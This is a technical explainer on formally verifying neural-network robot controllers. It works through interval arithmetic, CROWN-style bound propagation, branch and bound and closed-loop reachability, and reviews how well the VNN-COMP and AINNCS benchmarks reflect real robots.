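# Scalability benchmarks for neural network verification in robot control, and how well they reflect deployed robots

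## What does it mean to verify a neural network that controls a robot?

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves acceptably for every input in a given set. When the network controls a robot, the property to prove is usually about safety, for example that a wheeled robot never drives into a wall or that an aircraft never passes too close to another. Programs called verifiers search automatically for such proofs and for inputs that violate the property. Engineers want verifiers because a trained network is a large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the robot will react in situations its training did not include.

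### The network as a controller

The simplest kind of network is the feedforward network, in which data passes through a sequence of layers and never returns to an earlier one. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes each layer as z′ = σ(Wz + b). The layer multiplies the incoming vector z by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, called the activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts W and b in every layer.

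A neural network acts as a controller when its input describes the robot's situation and its output is a command. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) trained such controllers for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot common in research labs. The input has nine numbers: seven laser (lidar) distance readings spaced 30° apart, plus the angle and distance to the target. Two layers of 16 ReLU neurons follow, then three outputs for "forward", "left" and "right". At each control step, the robot reads its sensors, the network computes the outputs, and the robot carries out the action with the highest output. The network has 483 trained numbers, including one constant per neuron, which is tiny by the standards of modern machine learning.

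### Properties, instances and answers

A property is a statement of the form "if the input lies in the set X, the output lies in the set Y". For the Turtlebot, X might contain every sensor vector in which the front beam detects an obstacle close enough to hit in one step and the other beams measure enough room to turn. Y then contains the outputs for which "forward" is not the preferred action. X is a nine-dimensional box containing infinitely many sensor vectors.

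In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define an instance, or test problem, as a property, a network and a time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. Under their rules, the time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours, so it may have six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. A verifier may therefore fail on an instance that it could have solved with another ten minutes.

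A verifier can report that the property holds, that it is false, or that the run ended without an answer. If the property is false, the verifier should supply a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. In a simple example from the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), f(x) = x and the claim is that every input within 0.1 of 1 gives an output of at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample.

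Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. Users therefore care a lot about soundness, meaning that a verifier never declares a false property proven. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a benchmark for exposing wrong proofs, relies on the one easy check available, which is to look for a counterexample to a property the verifier claimed to prove. Finding one shows that the verifier is unsound, but if nobody finds one, a wrong proof can go unnoticed.

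A complete verifier always decides whether the property holds, given enough time. The definition in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires only that this time be finite, so a complete verifier may still exceed a competition's time limit and return no answer on a particular instance. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but some give up completeness to gain speed.

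### Why testing does not settle the matter

Testing means running the network, or the whole robot, on chosen inputs and observing what happens. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers methods that go beyond random trials to search for failures, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. A regulator may want that probability estimate. But each test checks a single input, so even a thousand passing tests leave infinitely many inputs unchecked, whereas a proof covers every input in a set.

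The Turtlebot experiments give an idea of how many failures can be missed by testing individual inputs. Amir and colleagues kept only the 780 controllers that had succeeded in at least 96% of training runs. They then used a verifier to check whether each controller could ever drive forward into an obstacle on the next step when it had room to turn. The verifier found that 752 of them could. The researchers also tried a gradient-based search, which starts from an input and repeatedly adjusts it towards a violation. The search found 1,421 violated collision properties, compared with 2,126 for the verifier, and it cannot prove that a property holds.

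The 752 robots can violate the property without crashing often, because the success rate averages over the situations that came up in training, whereas the property concerns the worst sensor reading in the set. A single bad reading violates the property, even if the robot rarely encounters that reading.

### A worked example

A network with two neurons is enough to show how a verifier works. Let

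f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1,

and let the property be f(x) ≤ 1.5. A human sees at once that f(x) is the absolute value of x, so the output never exceeds 1 and the property is true. A verifier has to get there by calculation.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, requires the least computation. It starts with lower and upper bounds on the input and uses them to calculate bounds for each layer in turn. The first neuron receives x, which lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The second receives −x, which also lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 2]. The upper bound of 2 exceeds 1.5, so the result is inconclusive.

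The interval [0, 2] is valid because it contains every true output, but it also contains many values that never occur. Such a set is called an over-approximation. The extra values appear because the calculation bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same x. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

The remedy is to split the input set at 0 and treat each half on its own:

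- For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is exactly 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so f(x) lies in [0, 1].
- For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is exactly 0, so f(x) again lies in [0, 1].

Both upper bounds are below 1.5 and the halves cover the whole input set, which proves the property. This method, called branch and bound, computes bounds, splits whatever remains undecided, and repeats. Splitting helped because both neurons were unstable on [−1, 1], meaning their inputs could be negative or positive. On each half, each neuron's input has a fixed sign, so every ReLU acts as a linear function.

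The number of splits needed depends on where the verifier cuts. If it had cut at −0.8, it would have computed an upper bound of 1.8 on the right-hand piece [−0.8, 1] and needed to split that piece again. If the property had been f(x) ≤ 0.9, no amount of splitting would have proved it, but evaluating f at the endpoint x = 1 would have immediately given a counterexample.

### Open-loop and closed-loop questions

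The two main kinds of verification are open-loop and closed-loop. Open-loop verification checks the network's output for a set of inputs and does not need to account for what the robot does next. For example, it can check whether the network ever chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Closed-loop verification checks how the robot behaves over time, for example whether it can collide with something in the next six seconds, starting anywhere in a given region. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses nearly the same two examples to separate the two kinds. In the closed-loop case, each command changes the robot's position, which changes the sensor readings that determine the next command. The verifier therefore needs equations of motion for the physical system, which control engineers call the plant.

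Proving the first statement does not prove the second. Suppose a robot somewhat heavier than a Turtlebot drives at a wall at 0.6 metres per second and can brake at 0.6 metres per second squared, so that it needs 0.3 metres to stop. Suppose also that a verifier has proved that the network never chooses "forward" when the wall is within 0.2 metres. The network may still choose "forward" until the gap is 0.2 metres. If the robot starts braking then, it hits the wall about 0.4 seconds later at roughly 0.35 metres per second. The open-loop proof is correct, but it does not account for the robot's momentum.

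The Turtlebot is an easier case, because it turns on the spot and only "forward" can cause a collision. Amir and colleagues used this fact when they wrote their property. But the property concerns sensor readings, not obstacles. At a distance of 0.2 metres, two neighbouring beams are about 10 centimetres apart, and a thin chair leg between them produces no close reading.

A robot can also pass the closed-loop check but fail the open-loop one. Its network may choose "forward" in front of an obstacle for some odd combination of readings that the robot never encounters on any run from its starting region.

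ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a real example. Its designers compressed a very large table of turn advisories into 45 small networks. Researchers have studied these networks heavily, but mostly by checking open-loop properties such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network outputs a turn advisory". In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked the closed loop, which includes the motion of both aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Working backwards from collision states, they searched for paths that began with the two aircraft out of range of each other, and found cases in which the early prototype steers its aircraft into a collision. These assumptions all favour the system, so relaxing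 them is very unlikely to make it safe.

In general form, a closed-loop problem has a set of starting states, a rule for getting from one state to the next, a set of unsafe states, and a horizon, the number of steps for which the robot must stay safe. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the rule as

next state = x + δ · (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε).

Here x is the current state, u(x) is the network's command, F and B describe the robot's dynamics, ε is a bounded disturbance and δ is the time step. With a step of 0.2 seconds, covering six seconds means applying the rule and evaluating the network 30 times. At each step, the verifier computes an over-approximation of the reachable set, which includes every state the robot could be in and possibly some it could not. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe at every step. If one does, the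 result is inconclusive, because the robot may not be able to reach that state.

That slack can grow quickly over repeated steps. Let x be a robot's sideways distance from a line, let the network compute u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, and let the robot's next position be x − 0.5u. The true distance halves at every step. Starting from x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic correctly bounds u in [−1, 1], but it then bounds the next position in [−1.5, 1.5] because it treats u and x as independent. After five steps the computed set extends to about 7.6 from the line, while the real robot is within 0.04 of it. The closed-loop bound is useless even though the network's bounds were exact at the first step. Akinwande and colleagues avoid much of this error by carrying the relation between variables forward from step to step, which takes more computation.

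Open-loop tools are still useful inside closed-loop ones. For example, the method in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) divides the state space into small cells, uses an open-loop verifier to find the commands the network can output in each cell, and then determines which cells can lead to unsafe states.

### What "scales" can mean

Ladner and colleagues say their competition aims to compare verification methods "in terms of scalability and speed". "Scalability" is ambiguous here because a verification problem can grow in several ways.

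A verification problem can grow in several ways. The network can have more neurons or more inputs, from nine for the Turtlebot to many thousands for a camera. The input set can be larger while the network stays the same. In the worked example, interval arithmetic without splitting proves f(x) ≤ 1.5 on [−0.7, 0.7], where its upper bound is 1.4, but fails on [−1, 1]. The horizon can be longer. At 0.2 seconds per step, a minute of driving takes 300 evaluations of the network, compared with 30 for six seconds. There can also be more instances to verify in an hour, which is what a developer with hundreds of candidate controllers cares about. Amir and colleagues ran 4,680 queries to sort through theirs.

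Progress in one of these directions need not carry over to another. Bak and Tran's method rounds the robot's state to a grid and runs the network on the grid points. The computation required therefore hardly depends on the network's size or architecture, but it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten grid values per input, five inputs give 100,000 combinations and nine give a billion. A verifier built on bound propagation scales differently, so describing either method as scalable is not very informative without specifying the direction.

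Two yearly competitions supply shared test problems for verifiers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes them as complementary, since VNN-COMP uses open-loop problems about networks and AINNCS, the category the report covers, uses closed-loop ones. Verifiers improve on these problems from year to year. Does success on them show what a verifier can prove about a working robot?

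## What makes verification take longer?

Verification takes longer when more neurons can switch on and off, the bounds are looser, there are more inputs, or the robot runs for longer. How well a benchmark represents a robot depends partly on which of these factors make its instances hard.

### Neurons that can switch

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If no neuron's input changes sign anywhere in the input set, the whole network acts as a single linear function there. A linear function on a box has its highest and lowest values at corners, and the signs of its coefficients show which corners, so the check takes very little computation. If a neuron's input does change sign, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to consider it both switched off (output 0) and switched on (output equal to input). With k unstable neurons there are up to 2^k combinations, each with its own linear function.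 That is up to 4.3 billion combinations for the Turtlebot controller, which has 32 ReLU neurons, and up to about 2 × 10^90 for one ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons.

These counts are upper limits. In the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), both neurons are unstable on [−1, 1], which allows four combinations, but they are never both on and are both off only at x = 0. In any network with one input and one layer, each neuron can switch at only one point, so 20 neurons divide the input line into at most 21 pieces, far fewer than 2^20 = 1,048,576. Extra inputs and layers make many more combinations possible, and which of them occur is not known in advance.

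The value of k depends on the input set as well as the network. A neuron that receives x + 0.3 is unstable for x in [−1, 1] but stable for x in [−0.1, 0.1]. Allowing for more sensor noise in a property can therefore turn an easy instance into a hard one for the same network.

Probably no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Problems in the class NP have solutions that are quick to check (here, a solution is a counterexample), and NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. An algorithm that always found a counterexample or ruled one out in polynomial time would also give fast algorithms for thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

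This theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size, including artificial ones that encode logic puzzles. It does not predict how long a verifier needs for a particular trained network, nor does it show that trained networks are easy to verify. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, although the same theorem applies to both sizes.

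The improvement came from postponing the splits. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It stores each neuron's input and output as separate variables and at first allows them to violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time and only occasionally splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many neurons.

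### The error from replacing a bend with straight lines

Most current verifiers postpone splitting differently, by replacing each unstable ReLU with a region that has straight edges. This makes the calculation linear again but introduces some error.

Let z be the neuron's input, with bounds l < 0 and u > 0. The graph of ReLU(z) runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this graph is the triangle with those three corners. The two lower edges say that the output y is at least 0 and at least z. The upper edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

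y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

To the left of 0, the true output is 0, so the gap between the line and the ReLU is the height of the line, which grows as z approaches 0. To the right of 0, the ReLU rises with slope 1 and the line with the smaller slope u/(u − l), so the gap shrinks and disappears at u. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals

−ul/(u − l).

The error is 0.5 for the interval [−1, 1] and 0.05 for [−0.1, 0.1]. It is about 0.09 for [−0.1, 1], so a neuron whose input range barely crosses zero adds little error, even if that range is wide.

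The triangle gives a tighter bound than interval arithmetic in the earlier example. On [−1, 1], the upper lines give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 because the x terms cancel. That proves f(x) ≤ 1.5 without splitting, whereas interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 2.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound, step by step

In a deeper network, the verifier has to pass these lines through several layers. CROWN, a widely used method for this, starts at the output and works backwards. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, calculate an example by hand on a network with two inputs, x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3]:

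- a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)
- c = ReLU(4a − 2b) and d = ReLU(2a + b)
- output f = −2c + d

Suppose the property is f ≥ −40. Interval arithmetic gives only f ≥ −56. That value would need c = 28 and d = 0 together, but c can reach 28 only if a = 7, and then d is at least 14. CROWN keeps track of part of this dependence:

1. Since 2a + b is never negative, d equals 2a + b exactly. The input of c lies in [−36, 28], so c is unstable. It has a negative weight in f, so a lower bound on f needs an upper bound on c, which the triangle supplies: c ≤ 0.4375(4a − 2b) + 15.75.
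2. Substituting both gives f ≥ −1.5a + 2.75b − 31.5.
3. Now a has a negative weight and needs its upper line, a ≤ 0.583(2x₁ + x₂) + 2.92. The weight of b is positive, so b needs a lower line, and the simplest is b ≥ 0.
4. The result is f ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.88, which is lowest at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, where it equals −42.

The true minimum is −33, so the property holds, but −42 is not good enough to prove it.

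In step 3, any line b ≥ α(−3x₁ + 4x₂) with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and CROWN's result depends on the choice of α. Setting α = 1 lowers the bound to −66, while α = 0.08 raises it to −40.7. α-CROWN searches for good values by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting every α in the direction that improves the bound. In a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN say they tune the bounds on neurons inside the network and the final bound together.

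The bound of −40.7 still falls just short, so the verifier branches. It splits on the sign of c's input, 4a − 2b:

- If 4a − 2b ≤ 0, then c = 0 and f = d, which is at least 0.
- If 4a − 2b ≥ 0, then c = 4a − 2b exactly, and f = −6a + 5b. The upper line for a, together with α = 0.175 for b, gives f ≥ −36.75.

Both bounds are above −40, so a single split proves the property. Neurons a and b are still unstable, but the verifier does not need to split them.

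Each split also rules out some inputs, which ordinary bound propagation ignores. β-CROWN takes this into account by adding a penalty term. For example, the function x has a minimum of −1 on [−1, 1]. If a split adds the condition x ≥ 0, subtracting βx with β ≥ 0 never raises the function's value in that half. The minimum of x − βx over all of [−1, 1] is therefore a valid lower bound for the half, and with β = 1 it is 0, which is exact. The verifier can tune β in the same way as α.

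Tuning α and β takes many passes through the network per case, but a tighter bound can reduce the number of cases by settling one that would otherwise split into two, then four, then eight. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values. For smaller networks, it can also use mixed integer programming, in which a 0-or-1 variable records whether each unstable neuron is on.

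GPUs help because a bound propagation pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications. The cases in branch and bound share the same weights and differ only in which neurons are fixed, so a GPU can bound many of them at once. A linear programming solver is much harder to run in parallel because it takes a long chain of steps that depend on each other. VNN-COMP offers a choice of machines of equal cost, and 10 of the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list ran on one with a modern GPU rather than one with twice as many processor cores and no GPU. But a GPU does not remove the exponential growth in the number of cases. If it handled 1,000 cases in the time of one, it would allow only about ten more levels of splitting in the same time, since 2^10 = 1,024.

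### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

A verifier can also divide the input set itself, as in the earlier example where it cut [−1, 1] at 0. If it cuts each of d inputs into n pieces, it has n^d boxes to check, a number that grows exponentially with d, as in Bak and Tran's grid. With only four pieces per input, the Turtlebot's nine inputs give about 262,000 boxes. A camera image with thousands of pixels would produce too many boxes to check, even with two pieces per pixel.

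Verification time depends on the number of inputs that vary independently. The quadrotor benchmark in AINNCS has 12 state variables, but only six of them vary in the starting set. The CROWN-Reach team, whose tool combines CROWN's bounds with equations of motion, cut these six into 8, 8, 8, 2, 1 and 1 pieces, which makes 1,024 boxes. Eight pieces in every direction would have made 262,144. Changes to an image can also be described with few parameters. The CIFAR biasfield benchmark, which Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli use in their experiments, uses 16 parameters to describe a smooth change in brightness across a picture, although its network has about 45,000 nodes.

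Splitting inputs tends to be faster than splitting neurons when there are few inputs and many unstable neurons. Halving an input's range narrows the range of every neuron that depends on it, so one split can make many neurons stable and tighten the triangle relaxations of the rest. Splitting a neuron directly stabilizes only that neuron. The advantage of splitting inputs disappears when there are many of them. Suppose a neuron adds up d inputs, each in [−1, 1], so its range has width 2d. Halving one input's range reduces that width by 1, which is a quarter of the total for two inputs but 0.05% for 1,000. If only ten neurons are unstable, splitting neurons needs at most 1,024 cases regardless of the number of inputs.

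Neuron splitting is guaranteed to finish, because once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, only linear problems are left. Input splitting may never finish if the output exactly touches the limit, since the computed bound can keep approaching the limit without reaching it.

The number of boxes can differ greatly between networks of the same size. The AINNCS navigation benchmark has two controllers that steer a simulated robot around an obstacle. Both have two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and run the same task for six seconds. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the CROWN-Reach team used 40 × 16 = 640 boxes for the controller with standard training and 5 × 5 = 25 for the other, whose training took whole sets of inputs into account. At 30 control steps per box, this means bounding the first network 19,200 times and the second 750 times.

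These box counts depend on the tool and its settings as well as the problem. For one controller in TORA, a benchmark about a cart on a spring, JuliaReach used 240 boxes and CROWN-Reach used 12. For a double pendulum controller, JuliaReach used 72 and CROWN-Reach used 225. Nobody showed that any of these counts was the smallest possible.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

In closed-loop verification, each control step starts from the over-approximation that the previous step left behind. Suppose every step adds a new error e and multiplies the old error by L. The error is e after one step, e + Le after two, and after T steps

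e(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

If each step multiplies the existing error by L = 1.01 and adds e = 0.001 metres, the error is about 0.064 metres after 50 steps and 14.4 metres after 500, which is more than 200 times as large.

The values of e and L are invented, but the step counts come from real benchmarks. The quadrotor benchmark runs for 50 control steps. CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, runs for ten seconds with a new command every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these frequent control steps may be why most tools fail on CartPole. The survey by Marzari and colleagues likewise describes reachability methods whose over-approximation grows with the horizon, so they need more splitting to stay precise.

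If L is below 1, the error levels off. With L = 0.99, it never exceeds e/(1 − L) = 0.1 metres. L depends on the verifier's calculation as well as the robot, so it can be above 1 even when a well-designed controller pulls nearby trajectories together. In the earlier example of a robot steering back to a line, the true distance halved at every step, but interval arithmetic multiplied its bound by 1.5.

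One reason for such growth is the wrapping effect. Suppose the reachable set is a square and the motion turns it by 45° at each step. A verifier that stores only boxes with horizontal and vertical sides has to wrap the tilted square in a larger box, whose sides are √2 times as long. It then turns that larger box and wraps it again. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

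Smaller steps make this worse. A turn of 0.01 radians widens the box by a factor of cos(0.01) + sin(0.01), or about 1.01. A full circle takes roughly 628 such steps, and by then the box is about 500 times too wide. The robot makes the same movement as it would with larger steps, but the calculation involves more wrappings.

### Sets that keep track of where they came from

Zonotopes avoid the wrapping in this example. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that can vary between −1 and 1. The square needs two vectors, one for each direction. The verifier turns the square exactly by turning both vectors, so after eight turns it has the original square again.

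Curved motion and unstable neurons still cause errors, which the verifier stores as additional vectors. The list grows over many steps, so tools have to merge vectors from time to time, which makes the set larger again. Zonotopes also have straight edges and are symmetric about their centre. The curve of points (s, s²) for s in [−1, 1] bends and has no such symmetry, so any zonotope around it contains many extra points. A polynomial zonotope allows products of the varying numbers, such as s², and can represent the curve exactly. CORA, one of the tools in AINNCS, uses polynomial zonotopes.

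A related approach, the Taylor model, writes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that covers everything the polynomial misses. Because each quantity is written in terms of the starting state, related quantities can cancel. For the robot steering back to its line, the next position is x − 0.5u, with u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x lies in [−r, r], the triangle relaxation with suitable slopes shows that u is between x − r/2 and x + r/2. The next position is then within r/4 of 0.5x, so it is at most 0.75r from the line, and the bound shrinks at every step. Starting from r = 1, the bound is 0.24 after five steps, compared with 7.6 for interval arithmetic and 0.03 for the real robot.

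CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network from CROWN with Taylor models of the robot's motion. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the motion, but uses zonotopes for the network.

More detailed polynomials take longer to compute. A full polynomial of degree 3 has 35 terms in four variables and 455 in the quadrotor's 12 variables. At degree 5, the 12-variable polynomial has 6,188 terms. This may be why the JuliaReach team kept to first order in the state variables in all the settings they list, and used higher orders only for time.

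Even with these methods, the error can grow uncontrollably. In the AINNCS spacecraft docking benchmark, simulated runs look stable, but the set that CORA computes "explodes over time". The set grows whether or not it is checked against the benchmark's nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to this condition, but it cannot fully explain CORA's result.

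### Giving up some certainty for speed

Loose bounds on neurons inside the network cause much of this extra work. In the two-input example, interval arithmetic puts the input of c in [−36, 28], but its true maximum is 22. Using 22 instead of 28 would raise CROWN's bound from −42 to about −34.6, enough to prove f ≥ −40 without splitting.

PT-LiRPA, which Marzari and colleagues proposed in a 2025 paper, estimates such ranges by running many random inputs through the network and recording the lowest and highest value that each neuron receives. These inputs rarely produce the exact extremes, so the method widens each range by a correction and then runs an ordinary verifier with the widened ranges. In the example, it obtains a lower bound of −34.9.

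With 350,000 samples at a time, sampling added less than half a second in total on each of seven image networks. On the 72 properties of CIFAR biasfield, it cut the total time of α,β-CROWN from 1,553.5 to 408.7 seconds and the number of unsolved properties from two to none. On TLLVerifyBench, whose networks have just two inputs, the time rose from 90.2 to 92 seconds. Branch and bound was already refining the loose bounds quickly there.

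In return, the user gives up soundness, because PT-LiRPA's answer may be wrong if an estimated range is too narrow. According to the paper, if each bound has a probability p of being wrong, confidence in the answer for a network with m neurons is at least 1 − 2mp. The text gives the loss of confidence as 0.01%, but the results tables list confidence of at least 99%, which allows up to a 1% chance of error.

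Even the 99% depends on assumptions. The correction for a lower bound is

(Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest sampled values and a describes how thinly the samples spread out near the minimum. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. It assumes that the low values follow a particular limiting distribution, which the paper justifies for smooth functions. ReLU networks are not smooth. The proposed remedy is to split all the ReLUs so that only linear pieces are left, yet the algorithm already relies on sampled ranges before its first split.

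It is also hard to see how the ranges could stay narrow at 99% confidence. Across 45,000 neurons, that confidence requires p to be about one in nine million, which makes the correction roughly nine million divided by a, times the gap between the two lowest samples. Marzari and colleagues report average corrections of about 8 to 10% of the lowest sampled value, but those are for p = 0.01.

A 1% chance of error may be acceptable for a single query, but developers often run thousands. If all 4,680 queries in the Turtlebot study had produced proofs at exactly 99% confidence, about 47 of those proofs could be expected to be wrong, with no indication of which.

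## Which benchmarks test the network on its own?

VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, is the main source of open-loop benchmarks. In 2026, 13 verifiers competed on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. Seven of the benchmarks are close to robot control, and the two leading verifiers each solved 489 of the 491 instances in those seven.

### How the competition works

All benchmarks store the network in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks, and the property in VNN-LIB, as a list of conditions that a counterexample would have to meet. For the property f(x) ≤ 1.5 on [−1, 1] from the earlier example, the conditions are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5. A verifier returns "unsat" if no input meets all the conditions, which means the property holds, and "sat" if it finds one that does.

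The VNN-LIB format limits which properties researchers can pose. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, who proposed the LinearizeNN benchmark, wanted to compare a controller's output with a linear function of its input. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express this comparison, so they added connections that copy the input to the network's output. Version 2.0, new in 2026, allows nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks.

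The organisers run every tool on equal-cost machines rented from Amazon. The GPU machine that most teams chose has 32 virtual processor cores, 128 GB of memory and a graphics card with 24 GB. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, and the organisers do not strictly enforce the six-hour cap on their total. According to Ladner and colleagues, the limits add up to 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 hours for a power grid benchmark.

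A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. It gets no points if it times out, crashes or ends without an answer, and no bonus for speed. Its score on each benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points. On ACAS Xu, for example, the verifier CORA solved 184 instances and the best tools solved 186, so CORA scored 98.9. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks.

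A tool can therefore score 100 with many instances unsolved, as long as no other tool did better. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on a benchmark of deliberately hard image classifiers after solving 38 of 60 instances. Benchmarks also carry equal weight whatever their size, so one of the 12 instances in cersyve counts as much as 90 of the 1,080 instances in a text classification benchmark.

The organisers check counterexamples but do not ask for proofs. A tool that answers "the property holds" gets 10 points unless someone produces a valid counterexample, so guessing "holds" raises the expected score whenever the chance of being caught is below 1 in 16. The tool SobolBox does something close to this. It samples the input set, searches around the most extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox earned full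 marks on LinearizeNN and TLL Verify Bench, whose networks have only four and two inputs, so sampling covers the input set well. On cGAN, two of its 21 answers were wrong. It lost 300 points for those two, gained 190 for the rest, and ended with a score of 0.

Rounding errors make even counterexamples awkward to check, because the same input can violate a property on one computer and narrowly fail to violate it on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output misses by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that answered "holds". Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points. This must have happened at least once on an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, because α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and another verifier, PyRAT, for 17 counterexamples, which makes 51 results.

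A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks and the extended track had six. Teams can also propose benchmarks, and the developers of α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators. For the image benchmark CIFAR100, they removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify, which keeps the benchmark difficult but also means that they decide what counts as difficult.

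### The benchmarks closest to robotics

The table lists these seven benchmarks and, for contrast, the image classifier VGGNet16. The sizes and input sets come from Ladner and colleagues, and the 2025 tracks come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Input set | Track in 2025 / 2026 |
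|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Choose turn advisories for an aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft positions, headings and speeds | Regular / regular |
| TLL Verify Bench | None (random functions) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The square [−2, 2]² | Regular / regular |
| cersyve | Certify the safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole bounded state space | Regular / regular |
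| LSNC-ReLU | Certify the stability of a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | Rings around the target state | Extended / regular |
| MetaRoom | Recognise indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Pixel ranges for tiny camera movements | Regular / regular |
| LinearizeNN | Steer a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 4 | Small regions of position, heading and two image variables | Regular / regular |
| cGAN | Generate road images and estimate distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges of distance and four image variables | Regular / regular |
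| VGGNet16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | Extended / regular |

Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU include the robot's equations of motion in the network, so they are open-loop only in form. LinearizeNN and cGAN have few inputs because their networks generate the camera image internally from a few numbers. Of the seven benchmarks, only ACAS Xu has a network that turns a few measurements directly into a command, as the Turtlebot controller does.

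### ACAS Xu

The designers of ACAS Xu replaced its table of advisories with neural networks because the table took up too much memory. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Together they contain about 600,000 parameters, or roughly 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, and strong right turn. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

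Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks when they introduced Reluplex in 2017. VNN-COMP checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances.

The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The limit in 2026 is 116 seconds per instance, which is six hours divided among the 186 instances. The verifiers α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 within that limit, usually in a few seconds. On one of the hardest instances, which CORA could not solve, α,β-CROWN took 12.9 seconds, PyRAT 13.1 and Vibecheck 18.1, not counting startup time.

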